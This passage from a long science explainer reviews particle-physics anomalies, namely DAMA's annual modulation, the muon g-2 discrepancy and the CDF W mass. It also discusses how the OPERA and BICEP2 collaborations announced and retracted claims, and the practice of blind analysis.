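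ANAIS contributes more to this than COSINE-100. At 2–6 keV, the COSINE-100 amplitude lies about halfway between zero and DAMA's value, so it would exclude little by itself. The two experiments are also not completely independent, because the same company grew their crystals from similar powder.

The teams checked that their methods would not have hidden a real cycle. They added DAMA's signal to thousands of simulated data sets and recovered almost its full amplitude. The ANAIS team also simulated changes in the share of real flashes that passed its selection. This share would have to vary by about 5% to create an appreciable chance of missing DAMA's cycle, but the measured variation was about 0.3%.

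Godse and Desai (2025), in *Search for Annual Modulation in Combined ANAIS 112 and COSINE 100 Data*, did an independent check using the first three years of data. They compared a yearly or other regular cycle with a constant rate and found Bayes factors between about 0.9 and 4, which are no real evidence for a cycle.

### Could the background subtraction create the cycle?

Besides dark matter, physicists have suggested that DAMA's cycle could come from seasonal changes in temperature, radon gas or cosmic-ray muons, or from helium leaking into the photomultipliers. Martinez and colleagues, who belong to the COSINE-100 and ANAIS teams, think these are unlikely to produce a cycle of the right size and timing year after year.

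Buttazzo, Panci and colleagues (2020), in *Annual modulations from secular variations: relaxing DAMA?*, pointed out that DAMA's analysis can also turn a slow drift into a yearly cycle. DAMA usually presents its results after subtracting each data set's average rate, and each data set covers about a year. If the background rises steadily, the rate is below average at the start of each data set and above average at the end. The next data set has a higher average, so the remaining rate drops back below zero and starts to rise again, producing a sawtooth pattern.

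If the background rises by an amount b each year, the best-fitting cosine has an amplitude of b/π and peaks three-quarters of the way through each data set. Many of DAMA/LIBRA's data sets start in early September, so the false peak would come in early June, when a dark matter signal should also peak. An amplitude of 10 counts per day per tonne per keV requires the background to rise by about 32 in the same units each year, or roughly 3 to 5% of the total rate.

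Some data sets started in other months, which would make the sawtooth irregular, but Buttazzo and colleagues found that it could still fit DAMA's published values. In *Annual modulations from secular variations: not relaxing DAMA?* (2020), Messina, Nardecchia and Piacentini objected that an acceptable fit was not enough and that the sawtooth had to be compared directly with a cosine.

The COSINE-100 team tried the method on its own data. Adhikari, Carlin and colleagues (2022), in *An induced annual modulation signature in COSINE-100 data by DAMA/LIBRA's analysis method*, obtained these amplitudes at 2–6 keV:

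| Data | Treatment of background | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| COSINE-100 | Smoothly falling curve | 4.1 ± 5.6 |
| COSINE-100 | Yearly averages, as in DAMA | −45.6 ± 5.6 |
| Simulated DAMA/LIBRA without dark matter | Yearly averages, as in DAMA | −9.8 ± 0.8 |

Yearly subtraction therefore produced a highly significant false cycle, which in the simulation was about as large as DAMA's. But the minus signs mean that it peaked in December instead of June. A false June peak needs a background that rises over time, and radioactive substances contribute less to the background as they decay.

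Bernabei, Belli and colleagues (2022), in *Dark Matter*, made the same point in DAMA's defence, arguing that a falling background would make a real June peak look smaller and so could not have created one. They had also repeated their analysis with a background that could vary over time, and the amplitude hardly changed. They calculated from higher-energy data that any false cycle would have an amplitude below 1.5.

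Noise from the photomultipliers could in principle increase with time. When Adhikari and colleagues selected events in a similar way to DAMA, some noise remained in their data below 2 keV. Bernabei and colleagues replied that their own noise was stable and made up much less than 1% of the selected events. DAMA's cycle also extends up to 6 keV, well above the energies where Adhikari and colleagues saw the remaining noise.

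The rising-background explanation therefore identifies a real weakness in DAMA's method but probably does not account for the cycle. DAMA could have settled the question by publishing its total event rate over time. Buttazzo and colleagues noted that a cycle this significant should be visible in a plot of the rate without any subtraction. DAMA had not released such data, and outsiders still could not reproduce its analysis in 2026, according to Martinez and colleagues. COSINE-100 and ANAIS have published their processed data.

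### Do all the crystals respond in the same way?

The comparison between the experiments has one important weakness. A recoiling nucleus produces less light than an electron with the same energy, and physicists call the ratio the quenching factor. Detectors are usually calibrated with gamma rays, which transfer their energy to electrons, so a recoiling nucleus appears to have less energy than it does.

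In 1996 DAMA measured a quenching factor of 0.30 for sodium. More recent measurements by other groups gave a lower value, about 0.13 for a sodium nucleus with 10 keV of energy. With these values, that nucleus would appear at 3 keV in DAMA but at 1.3 keV in COSINE-100. If the crystals differ this much, the two experiments would record the same dark matter collisions at different apparent energies, and comparing their results at 2–6 keV would be misleading.

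Both teams therefore repeated their searches in the energy range where DAMA's signal should appear in their crystals. For ANAIS, with a constant quenching factor of about 0.2, this range was 1.3 to 4.0 keV. ANAIS measured an amplitude of 0.0 ± 2.3, which excludes DAMA's signal at 4.2 sigma. COSINE-100 measured 1.3 ± 2.7 in its own adjusted range.

A difference in quenching factors therefore does not seem able to save the dark matter explanation. If dark matter struck electrons instead of nuclei, the difference would not matter. Some uncertainty remains for nuclei, because the quenching factor may change with energy and nobody outside DAMA has measured it in DAMA's crystals. The ANAIS team also used a neutron source, as DAMA had, and obtained lower values than DAMA's. This suggests that the difference may come from the 1996 measurement rather than the crystals.

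### A claim that its authors have not withdrawn

At 13.7 sigma, chance would produce DAMA's cycle only about once in 10⁴² tries, so even an enormous trial factor would make no practical difference. But as with BICEP2, the significance is evidence that the signal exists and doesn't identify its cause.

Bernabei and colleagues treated the 13.7 sigma signal as evidence for dark matter itself. They argued that nobody had found another effect that could reproduce all its features, and that null results elsewhere were compatible with theirs in many models. The first argument has some force, since the list of required features is long. But OPERA's physicists could not explain their early neutrinos either until they found the bad connection. The second argument does not work against COSINE-100 and ANAIS, which used the same detector material, unless their crystals respond very differently from DAMA's.

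These two experiments reached only 4.7 sigma even when combined, but physicists learned more from them about the cause of DAMA's signal than they would have from another decade of DAMA data. In *Hunting dark matter*, Kahlhoefer and colleagues conclude that DAMA's observation has not been established as a detection of dark matter. The five-sigma convention helps a team decide when to claim a discovery, but it does not require the team to withdraw the claim when others fail to reproduce it.

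### Tests still running in 2026

ANAIS collected data until January 2026, long enough to test DAMA's signal at about five sigma. The ANAIS and COSINE-100 teams plan a fuller joint analysis that includes the complete ANAIS data. COSINE-100's crystals are now in an upgraded experiment, COSINE-100U, which began taking data in a deeper Korean laboratory in September 2025. The upgrade collects about 50% more light from each flash, which should make low-energy events easier to detect.

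Other planned experiments could help to identify the cause of DAMA's cycle:

- SABRE plans to put sodium iodide detectors in both Gran Sasso and an Australian gold mine. Dark matter should produce a June peak in both places, while an effect that follows the local seasons should differ between them.
- COSINUS, which physicists are preparing at Gran Sasso, will measure heat as well as light. The heat signal gives the energy of a recoiling nucleus more directly, so the result will depend less on the quenching factor.
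- PICOLON, in Japan, has grown crystals as pure as DAMA's and plans to build a 250-kilogram detector.

The most direct test would use DAMA's own crystals, which Italy's National Institute for Nuclear Physics now keeps at Gran Sasso. Martinez and colleagues want physicists to measure the crystals' purity, quenching factors and stability. Efforts to arrange independent tests are under way.

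## When the prediction changes: the muon g-2 anomaly

An anomaly is a difference between a measured value and a predicted one, and either can be wrong. For about twenty years, the muon seemed slightly more magnetic than the Standard Model predicted. In June 2025, the difference reached 5.8 sigma relative to the prediction theorists had agreed on in 2020, but it almost disappeared relative to a new prediction published a week earlier. Theorists had replaced one term in the calculation, while the measured value had hardly changed.

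### What g-2 is

A muon is 207 times heavier than an electron and decays after about two microseconds. It behaves like a tiny bar magnet, whose strength is proportional to a number called g. According to the theory that Paul Dirac published in 1928, g should be exactly 2. The first measurement, in 1957, gave 2.00 ± 0.10, as Gorringe (2026) recounts in a review of muon experiments. The true value is slightly larger because the muon interacts with virtual particles, which appear and vanish too quickly for anyone to detect them directly. Physicists describe the excess as

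a = (g − 2)/2

which is about 0.00116592.

Every kind of particle can contribute to a, including kinds that nobody has discovered. In most theories, a heavy unknown particle would change a by an amount proportional to the square of the muon's mass. The same formula applies to the electron, so the muon is about 43,000 times as sensitive. Physicists therefore use muons to look for new particles, although they can measure the electron's magnetism far more precisely.

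### How a storage ring measures it

At Fermilab, near Chicago, physicists sent muons into a ring-shaped magnet with a very uniform field. The field bends the muons' path into a circle, and it also makes their spin axes turn. If g were exactly 2, the spin would turn at the same rate as the direction of travel, so a muon that started with its spin pointing forwards would keep it that way. Because g is a little larger, the spin gradually gets ahead, at a frequency

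ω = a × (e/m) × B

where e and m are the muon's charge and mass and B is the strength of the field. The experiment therefore measures a directly, and nobody has to measure g to ten digits and subtract 2.

Each muon decays into a positron and two neutrinos, and the most energetic positrons tend to fly off in the direction of the muon's spin. Detectors inside the ring record more of these positrons when the spin points forwards than when it points backwards, so the count rises and falls about 229,000 times a second. The team measured the magnetic field using the frequency at which protons precess in it, about 61.8 million times a second. Multiplying the ratio of the two frequencies by constants measured in other experiments gives a. Colleagues kept the exact frequency of the analysts' clock secret from them until the end.

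*Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) lists the corrections for the last three years of data, which total 572 parts per billion. The largest, 347 parts per billion, allows for the electric fields that stop the muons from drifting up or down. The systematic uncertainty is 76 parts per billion.

### Why the prediction depends on one difficult term

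The table shows the parts of the prediction in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025), published for the Muon g-2 Theory Initiative. The Initiative is an international group of theorists and experimenters that has worked since 2017 to agree on a single predicted value. From here on, all values of a and its parts are in units of 10⁻¹¹.

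| Source | Contribution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic force | 116,584,718.8 | 0.2 |
| Weak force | 154.4 | 0.4 |
| Hadronic vacuum polarization | 7,045 | 61 |
| Hadronic light-by-light scattering | 115.5 | 9.9 |
| Total | 116,592,033 | 62 |

Hadronic vacuum polarization makes up only 0.006% of the total but causes nearly all the uncertainty. Hadrons are particles made of quarks, such as protons and pions. This contribution arises because a virtual photon near the muon can briefly turn into quarks and antiquarks and back again. For the electromagnetic force, theorists can add up a series of ever smaller corrections. This doesn't work for quarks at low energies, because the strong force is too strong there for the corrections to shrink.

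One way around the problem is to use collision data. When an electron and a positron annihilate, they produce a virtual photon that can turn into hadrons, and the rate at which this happens determines the size of the term. A formula equivalent to the one that Aliberti and colleagues use gives the main part of it as

α²/(3π²) × ∫ (K(s)/s) R(s) ds

where s is the square of the collision energy and α is the strength of the electromagnetic force. R(s) is the rate of hadron production divided by the rate for pairs of muons. K(s) is a known weighting function that falls roughly as 1/s, so low energies count most. About 73% of the result comes from collisions that produce just two pions, according to Zhang (2026), in *Review of hadronic vacuum polarization calculations via e+e− measurements*. An error of 1% in the two-pion rate therefore changes the prediction by about 50, more than three times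 the final uncertainty of the muon measurements.

Physicists can also calculate the term from the equations of the strong force, with a few measured quantities such as particle masses as inputs. In lattice QCD, they replace continuous space and time with a grid of points and solve the equations on a supercomputer. They repeat the calculation with finer grids and extrapolate to a spacing of zero. They also have to correct for the size of the simulated box, which is often only a few times the width of a proton. Before 2020, lattice calculations were so uncertain that most results agreed with both the collision data and the value needed to match the muon experiments.

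### From three sigma to almost six

Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York measured the muon's anomalous magnetic moment to a precision of 540 parts per billion in the early 2000s. Zaid (2025), in *Run 2/3 measurement of the muon anomalous magnetic moment*, puts the original discrepancy between measurement and prediction at nearly three sigma and says that better calculations later raised it to 3.7 sigma. Fermilab then repeated the experiment with far more muons.

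| Measurement | Prediction | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven | Early calculations | Nearly 3 sigma |
| Brookhaven | Later calculations | 3.5 to 3.7 sigma |
| Average with Fermilab's first result, April 2021 | Theory Initiative, 2020 | 4.2 sigma |
| Average with Fermilab's second result, August 2023 | Theory Initiative, 2020 | Just over 5 sigma |
| Average with Fermilab's final result, June 2025 | Theory Initiative, 2020 | 5.8 sigma |
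| Average with Fermilab's final result, June 2025 | Theory Initiative, 2025 | 0.6 sigma |

The figure for August 2023 was calculated from the published values. Zaid, who presented the result for the collaboration, did not quote a sigma for it and pointed out that the predictions no longer agreed with one another. The "four sigma" that Lyons gave in July 2023 predates this result. He warned then that even if the discrepancy persisted, it would be hard to tell whether the theory was wrong, the experiment was wrong or new particles existed.

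The 5.8 sigma figure comes from *Reconciling the Standard Model with the muon anomaly* (2026), an article by CNRS, the French national research centre. It is above the usual discovery threshold and well above the four sigma that Lyons had suggested for this quantity. But the significance depended almost entirely on the uncertainty of the 2020 prediction, which was about 43, compared with 14.5 for the measurements. Even a perfect measurement would have raised the significance only to about 6.1 sigma. The claim was therefore fragile in the same way as any result dominated by systematic uncertainty, although here the doubtful uncertainty was in the theory.

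### A lattice result and a conflicting experiment

The Theory Initiative's 2020 prediction, based on collision data, put the main part of hadronic vacuum polarization at 6,931 ± 40. In the same year, the BMW (Budapest-Marseille-Wuppertal) collaboration completed the first lattice calculation precise enough to compete. Its value, about 7,075, was 2.1 sigma higher and close to the value needed to match the muon measurements. Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues (2026), in *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment*, write that the size of the result surprised them.

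A single new calculation at 2.1 sigma was a weak reason to abandon a well-tested method, so other lattice groups checked the part they could calculate most precisely, which covers intermediate distances of 0.4 to 1.0 femtometres (a femtometre is a millionth of a billionth of a metre). In *Hybrid calculation of hadronic vacuum polarization in muon g-2 to 0.48%*, Boccaletti, Borsanyi and colleagues (2024) compared their value for the largest contribution in this range with eight other lattice results, and all agreed within one sigma. A value based on the older collision data differed by 4.3 sigma. The groups represent quarks on the grid in different ways, so they are unlikely to have all made the same error in extrapolating to zero grid spacing.

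The disagreement among the collision experiments grew in 2023, when the CMD-3 experiment in Novosibirsk reported a higher two-pion rate than any earlier experiment. CMD-3 took data at a series of beam energies. KLOE in Italy and BaBar in California kept the beam energy fixed and used events in which an electron or positron had emitted a photon before colliding, which lowered the collision energy. The table shows the two-pion contribution from collision energies between 0.6 and 0.88 GeV, based on values Zhang compiled.

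| Experiment | Method | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| KLOE | Emitted photon | 3,606 ± 21 |
| BESIII | Emitted photon | 3,618 ± 36 |
| CMD-2 | Energy scan | 3,665 ± 34 |
| SND, 2020 | Energy scan | 3,667 ± 32 |
| BaBar, 2009 | Emitted photon | 3,701 ± 27 |
| CMD-3 | Energy scan | 3,793 ± 30 |

KLOE and CMD-3 differ by 187, or about five sigma if their uncertainties are independent. That is most of the muon anomaly, which was about 260 in 2025, so CMD-3's result gave much less reason to believe in new particles than KLOE's did. The choice of method does not explain the disagreement, because CMD-3's result is also well above that of its predecessor, CMD-2, which scanned the energy in the same way.

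### The 2025 switch

The Theory Initiative had dealt with an earlier disagreement between KLOE and BaBar by widening the uncertainty of its average. With CMD-3 included, Aliberti and colleagues decided that no average would be meaningful and found no scientific grounds for leaving out any experiment. They therefore gave no value based on collision data and used an average of lattice calculations, 7,132 ± 61, for the main part of the term.

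This raised the term by 201, or 2.9%. A new estimate of light-by-light scattering added about 24 more, and the total prediction rose by 223. The measurements are now only 38 ± 63 above it. The anomaly disappeared because the central value of the prediction rose, not because the new prediction is less precise. If theorists had only widened the uncertainty to 62, the discrepancy would still have been about 4.1 sigma.

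The lattice value was the better choice in 2025 because the lattice groups agreed with one another, while the collision experiments disagreed. However, theorists already knew roughly what value would match the muon measurements, which could have biased their work. BMW's next calculation, in 2024, had the best protection against this bias. The team multiplied its data by random numbers it did not know and removed them only when the analysis was final. The result was again close to the value the muon measurements required.

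Agreement to within 0.6 sigma does not exclude new particles. The uncertainty is 63, so an effect of 150, more than half the size of the old anomaly, would still be compatible with the data.

### How well the measurement held up

Fermilab's final result has a precision of 127 parts per billion, slightly better than planned. It agrees with Brookhaven's value and Fermilab's earlier ones. The team found three small problems in its earlier analyses, including a sign error in one correction. Fixing them shifted the 2023 result by 98 parts per billion, more than its quoted systematic uncertainty of 70 parts per billion. But the prediction moved by about 1,900 parts per billion, nearly twenty times as much.

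Fermilab reused Brookhaven's storage ring, so the two experiments were not completely independent. The beam and the detectors were very different, though, and Aguillard and colleagues treat the systematic uncertainties as unrelated. An experiment at J-PARC in Japan will use a largely different method. Its expected initial precision of about 400 parts per billion would be enough to reveal an error as large as the old anomaly.

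### The conflict that remains

Nobody has yet explained why the two methods predict different values of *a*, or why the collision experiments disagree with one another. Boccaletti and colleagues partly avoided the problem with a hybrid calculation, published in *Nature* in April 2026. They used the lattice for more than 95% of the term and collision data for the longest distances, where lattice calculations are least precise. The long-distance part depends mostly on low-energy collisions, for which the experiments agree. Their value of 7,151 ± 34 gives a prediction only 0.5 sigma from the measurements.

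They also compared the lattice with each collision experiment separately at intermediate distances. The difference was 6.2 sigma for KLOE, 3.5 for BaBar's 2009 data and 1.3 for CMD-3. KLOE's larger difference does not identify a mistake in its work.

In November 2026 the BaBar team published a new analysis with about twice as much data. Pions and muons leave similar tracks. In 2009 the team told them apart using its detector's particle identification, but this time it used the different angles at which they tend to fly off. *A New Precise Measurement of the e+e−→π+π−(γ) Cross Section* (Lees, Poireau and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-pion contribution of 5,259 ± 52 between 0.3 and 1.4 GeV, compared with 5,133 ± 38 in 2009. In the narrower range that most experiments cover, the new result is within one sigma of CMD-3 but differs from KLOE by 4.2 sigma and from BESIII by 3.0. It is also consistent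 with recent lattice calculations.

This favours the higher prediction, but the result changed substantially before publication. *New precise measurement of the e+e− → π+π−(γ) cross section with BABAR* (2026) describes a preliminary version that agreed well with the 2009 value. The contribution between 0.5 and 1.4 GeV then rose from 4,562 to 4,652, an increase of about five times the systematic uncertainty the team first quoted. Both versions use the same collisions, so chance is unlikely to explain much of the increase. The higher value needs confirmation from another experiment.

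Physicists have proposed at least two explanations for the conflict. One concerns the simulations that experiments use to correct for extra photons. BaBar found that the standard program, Phokhara, predicts about 25% too many energetic photons of one kind and leaves out events with three energetic photons, which make up about 3.5% of the data. Zhang says that these flaws do not affect BaBar's 2009 result, but that experiments that rely heavily on Phokhara need to check theirs. The flaws could affect the KLOE and BESIII results, although nobody has shown that they account for those experiments' low values.

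The other explanation is theoretical. Jegerlehner (2026) argues in *Lepton Magnetic Moments* that most of the gap between the collision data and the lattice disappears after a correction for mixing between the photon and the rho meson, a short-lived particle that decays into two pions. The correction would apply to all the collision data, so it would not by itself explain why KLOE and CMD-3 disagree.

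Further lattice work has found the same conflict in a much smaller part of the term. Beltran, Conigli and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD*, calculated this part as about −102, 4.6 sigma from a value based on collision data without CMD-3. The result adds little independent evidence because it uses the same kind of lattice data as the group's earlier work on the main part. *Short-Distance-Free Leptonic g-2* (2026), a theory paper from October, describes the tension as persistent and proposes combining the magnetism of the muon and the electron so that many of the uncertainties cancel.

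New data may help more. Physicists at the Belle II experiment in Japan are analysing its two-pion events, and a team at CERN is preparing MUonE, which will determine hadronic vacuum polarization by scattering muons off electrons. Because this approach does not require measuring hadron production, it could test both existing methods.

### The W boson, where the measurement is the suspect

In 2022 CDF, whose detector had stopped collecting data in 2011, reported a W boson mass of 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV. The Standard Model predicts about 80,357 ± 6 MeV, so the discrepancy was seven sigma, larger than the muon anomaly ever became. Like the muon anomaly, it concerned a single number, with no range of masses to search.

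In this case the other measurements supported the prediction. ATLAS obtained 80,366.5 ± 15.9 MeV in 2024, and CMS obtained 80,360.2 ± 9.9 MeV later that year. CMS was about as precise as CDF, and their results differ by more than five sigma, so at least one of them must have made an error or underestimated its uncertainty, whether or not the Standard Model is right. CDF is more likely to be at fault because it also disagrees with ATLAS, but these comparisons don't show what went wrong.

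Lyons noted in 2023 that a weighted average of all the W mass measurements reduced the discrepancy only slightly, because CDF's measurement had so much weight due to its small uncertainty. The Theory Initiative faced a similar problem with the two-pion data and stopped averaging those data.

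## How collaborations decide to announce a result, and how they withdraw one

In September 2011 OPERA's members had a six-sigma result that contradicted relativity, and they disagreed about whether to make it public. The five-sigma convention could not help them decide, because they were worried about an undetected error, not a statistical fluke. They had to decide how many more checks to make, and whether to make them before or after announcing the result.

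### OPERA's vote

Nautilus' *The Data That Threatened to Break Physics* tells the story from the perspective of Antonio Ereditato, the spokesperson for OPERA. An analyst called him in late winter to say he had seen something strange. Ereditato had his colleagues check the measurement repeatedly from spring until the day of the announcement, though some checks had to wait because OPERA could not stop the beam from CERN. Then the news leaked. Ereditato did not want to claim a discovery, but he thought that if he refused to comment, people would accuse him of hiding a result that taxpayers had paid for.

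He proposed posting the paper as a preprint and presenting it at scientific seminars, then sending it to a journal. Physics World reported that the discussion became so animated that the collaboration put the proposal to a vote. A majority supported it, and each member then decided whether to sign the paper. About 10 senior members of the roughly 170-person collaboration chose not to.

The dissenters, including Caren Hagner, who led the Hamburg group, and Luca Stanco, who led the Padua group, wanted several more months to check the timing and the statistics. Hagner said many of her colleagues were convinced that any mistake found would not be OPERA's, but she was less sure. "There are so many things that people outside can't check," she said, and she wanted OPERA to check them before publishing.

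Some of those who signed the preprint had doubts too. One of them, Laura Patrizii, the leader of the Bologna group, later said in Yale Scientific's *Faster Than Lightspeed* that she had been "almost sure it was wrong".

The announcement was cautious. OPERA called its result an "anomaly" and avoided the words "evidence" and "discovery". In its press release, CERN (2011) said that independent measurements were needed before anyone could refute or establish the effect. Most headlines were less careful. The New York Times wrote that neutrinos "may have" broken the speed limit, but The Daily Telegraph, The Guardian and Scientific American left out the "may".

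### From the journal submission to the resignations

In early October an unnamed member told Physics World that up to half the collaboration opposed submitting the paper to a journal straight away. Many changed their minds after the short-pulse test, in which the neutrinos still arrived early. Ereditato recalled that the critics then "had no more argument" and that he himself began to feel afraid. OPERA submitted the paper to the *Journal of High Energy Physics* on 17 November. Overbye (2011), in *Scientists Report Second Sighting of Faster-Than-Light Neutrinos*, asked Ereditato about the people who had refused to sign in September, and he replied that they had all signed.

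The test had not checked the timing equipment. Alvaro de Rujula, a theorist at CERN, saw this at once and told Overbye he would bet that OPERA's physicists were "still making and not finding the very same error".

Within about three weeks of the submission, OPERA remeasured its optical fibre and found the unexpected delay. Adam and colleagues write that tracing the delay to the bad connection took until mid-February. On 23 February 2012 CERN said in a published note that OPERA had found two possible faults and that both needed further tests.

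About eleven weeks passed between the first sign of a problem and the public disclosure. OPERA had a reason to wait, since it did not yet know when the connection had come loose. But outsiders spent the winter debating a result that the collaboration already had a specific reason to doubt.

On 28 March the experiments at Gran Sasso presented their findings at a public seminar, and all the results now agreed with relativity. The next day, OPERA's group leaders held a vote of no confidence in Ereditato and in Dario Autiero, the physics coordinator. Cold Facts' *Leaders of faster-than-light experiment step down* (2012) reported 16 votes against the two men and 13 for them, with several abstentions. Commissariat (2012), in *Spokesperson for the OPERA collaboration resigns*, reported 55% against, which matches 16 of 29 votes. Forcing the leaders out required two thirds, which would have meant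 20 of those 29 votes. Ereditato resigned anyway, apparently within minutes of the result, and Autiero the day after.

The loose cable was only part of the reason for the vote. An OPERA source told Cold Facts that the complaints about Ereditato concerned his management, while those about Autiero concerned the measurement. Stanco said that any collaboration can make technical errors, but he objected to how OPERA had talked to the media and thought it should have done "the famous cable test" before sending the paper to a journal.

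Ereditato defended himself in a statement quoted in *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down* (Reich, 2012), saying that OPERA had been right to release an uncomfortable result for scrutiny and then look for an instrumental cause. Years later, he told Nautilus that the few who had voted against the announcement "were right, eventually".

Hagner was right that only OPERA's own physicists could find the fault, because only they could remeasure the fibre. But the announcement brought the outside help that Ereditato had hoped for. CERN rearranged its beam within weeks to produce short pulses. Votano, who directed the Gran Sasso laboratory at the time, writes in *Il fantasma dell'Opera* (2017) that teams on three other experiments there then decided to measure the neutrinos' speed and improved their timing systems to do it. ICARUS got its contradictory result from the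 short pulses, so the claim would have been in serious doubt by March 2012 even if nobody had found the loose cable.

Still, OPERA did not need outside help to remeasure the fibre. If it had waited until the winter shutdown, it would probably have had no result to announce.

### BICEP2's press conference

No one on the BICEP2 team dissented publicly. On 17 March 2014 the team put a draft paper and a large amount of data online, gave a webcast talk for cosmologists, and then held a press conference at Harvard. No journal had reviewed the paper. The press release, titled "First Direct Evidence of Cosmic Inflation", said that dust was "highly unlikely" to have produced the pattern.

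Steele (2015), in *On the coverage of BICEP2*, asked the people involved how they had planned the announcement. John Kovac, who led the experiment, said that the results were overdue after many years of funding. The team had missed the deadline for a large astronomy conference in January, the next suitable meeting was months away, and Kovac did not know when rival experiments would report. A webcast would let scientists ask questions immediately, and the European Space Agency had used the same format for Planck's results in 2013. Kovac had wondered whether the server could cope with a thousand visitors, and it crashed after the webcast drew far more traffic, with nearly 7 million hits in the first day.

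The team kept the result secret because the field was so competitive, which made it hard for reporters to find critics. Most reporters learned the subject of the press conference only when it began, and had a few hours to write. Fewer than a dozen heard in advance, including Michael Lemonick, who wrote for *Time* and *Scientific American*. Harvard gave him the names of a few outside cosmologists who had seen the results, and asked him not to talk to anyone at Princeton, where several of the later critics worked. He found out afterwards that everyone on the list was a theorist with little or no experience of judging an experiment.

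The team did not control all its publicity either. Stanford, where one of the four principal investigators worked, released a video of him bringing the news and champagne to Andrei Linde, one of the inventors of inflation. The video had almost three million views within about a year. Kovac had not known about it and said it lacked the caveats the collaboration had agreed to use.

Brian Keating, a founding member of the team, was franker about its motives in Nautilus, where he described the choice as "Publish, or else our Nobel dreams might perish." The team had asked the Planck collaboration for its dust measurements, but Planck would not share them. Keating and his colleagues suspected that Planck had seen the same signal and was about to announce it first. He had complained by email about the use of numbers taken from a Planck conference slide, but he eventually agreed to publish, as did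 everyone else.

### Was it a mistake to go public before peer review?

In the 2014 *Nature* article *Big Bang blunder bursts the multiverse bubble*, the cosmologist Paul Steinhardt argued that collaborations should announce future results only after expert referees have examined the work, and that any press conference should come with enough data for others to verify the result.

Keating said the team didn't wait for review because it takes months, and a competitor could have published in the meantime. He also said that the only outsiders who understood the technical details were competitors, so sending them the paper in confidence would have given them a head start on their own funding proposals. The team put everything online, which let the whole field review the work at once.

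The fear of losing priority explains the team's hurry but does not justify a press conference, since a dated public preprint would have established who was first. The point about reviewers is stronger. Because the BICEP2 data were public, Flauger and colleagues were able to finish their reanalysis by early May, less than two months after the announcement.

Referees would probably not have stopped the claim. The team removed the model based on the Planck slide on the advice of two anonymous referees for *Physical Review Letters*, but kept the headline numbers in the abstract. Those referees could already read the public criticism, and they might well have asked for fewer changes if they had seen the paper in private in March.

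The astrophysicist Peter Coles took a middle position that fits the evidence better. In the blog post *Has BICEP2 bitten the dust?* (2014), he expressed reservations about how the team had communicated its result. But he would not go as far as Steinhardt, and he blamed most of the hype on overexcited theorists. In *Galactic dust sounds death knell for BICEP2 gravitational wave claim* (Physics World, 2015), he said the team had been right to publish but "should have been far more moderate in their claims". If the team had published the same paper and data under a title such as "B modes detected, dust not excluded", cosmologists would have scrutinized it just as closely, and the team would have had much less to take back.

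Critics compared BICEP2 with cold fusion. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature, but other laboratories failed to reproduce it reliably. A reader of the blog post *hype bicep2 and all that* (2014) noted that the chemists had been widely criticised for "publication by press conference" and saw no meaningful difference between their announcement and BICEP2's. The physicist Douglas Natelson replied that this was harsh, because Pons and Fleischmann had been out of their depth. Anyone could also download BICEP2's data on the first day, whereas scientists who wanted to test cold fusion at first had only news reports and a short paper with few details.

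### Leaks, headlines and pride

Many physicists defend early announcements by arguing that a large collaboration cannot keep a secret. Strassler, in *Everybody's a Critic* (2012), thought that OPERA should have done far more checks before announcing its result. But a blogger had already leaked the result, and Strassler doubted that OPERA could have kept it quiet for the months it took to find the bad connection. An article on Science 2.0 went further, arguing that physicists should stop trying to keep such results secret and instead teach the public that most surprising effects disappear under examination.

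After a leak, a collaboration can say that it is still checking the result instead of holding a seminar. That would have been uncomfortable for OPERA, but rumours about an unfinished analysis are easier to recover from than an official announcement.

The main disadvantage of announcing early is that corrections attract less attention. Steele found more than 500 articles and blog posts about BICEP2 from the day of the announcement and another 500 from the day after. Keating pointed out that the team held no press conference and made no viral video when it gave up the claim. The SLAC laboratory in California still has its original story online, *Physicists Find Evidence of Cosmic Inflation* (Carey, 2014). It has added a note that "the data interpretation presented in this story has changed", but readers would have to look elsewhere to learn that the evidence in the headline no longer exists.

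Other scientists can also act on a claim before anyone corrects it. Steinhardt wrote in his article that the BICEP2 announcement had influenced academic appointments, the rejection of papers and grants, and government planning of large projects. He gave no figures in that passage and was a long-standing critic of inflation, so it is hard to know how large these effects were.

Another worry is that people will find a claim harder to abandon once they have made it in public. Both cases show some sign of this. Ereditato told Overbye in November 2011 that "we are convinced", and the BICEP2 team still favoured gravitational waves in its June 2014 paper. But both teams gave up their claims within eleven months of announcing them. Marc Kamionkowski, a theorist who had spoken enthusiastically at the Harvard press conference, said in January 2015 that he no longer believed BICEP2 had detected gravitational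 waves. DAMA's physicists have defended their claim for far longer, though they announced it less spectacularly. These cases give little support to the idea that publicity itself makes people stubborn.

### Blind analysis

In a blind analysis, the analysts fix their methods before anyone sees the result, so they have less opportunity to influence it. They seldom do so deliberately, but people tend to stop looking for mistakes once a number seems right.

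Analysts can hide the answer from themselves in several ways. In a search for a new particle, they can close off the part of the data where the signal would appear, choose their selections using simulations and the remaining data, and then look at the hidden part, or "open the box". In a measurement of a single number, they can add a secret offset or, as OPERA did, leave out some of the calibrations until the end.

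The muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab hid its result from its own analysts by slightly altering the rate of the digital clock they used to time the rise and fall of the positron count. The analysts could count the ticks in each cycle, but they could not convert ticks into seconds precisely enough to calculate the muon's magnetism. Altering the clock by a few parts in a million was enough to hide the old discrepancy with theory, which was about two parts in a million. For the first result, two people outside the collaboration knew the true rate and kept it in sealed envelopes. The team opened an envelope in February 2021, after its members voted that the analysis was finished.

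Blinding could not protect OPERA against a faulty instrument, and it would not have stopped BICEP2's team from trusting its dust models too much.

Blinding can also put a team in an awkward position if unblinding reveals an absurd result. *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO* (Weinstein, 2017) describes a 2003 search of two months of LIGO data for short bursts of gravitational waves. The team had fixed all its rules in advance, and one event passed them, with a signal in all three detectors. The signal came from the noise of a propeller plane flying low over the site at Hanford, in Washington state, together with a chance fluctuation in the Louisiana detector. Microphones at Hanford had recorded the plane clearly, but the team had no rule for rejecting aircraft noise because private planes were not allowed to fly there, and this pilot had done so only because he or she was lost.

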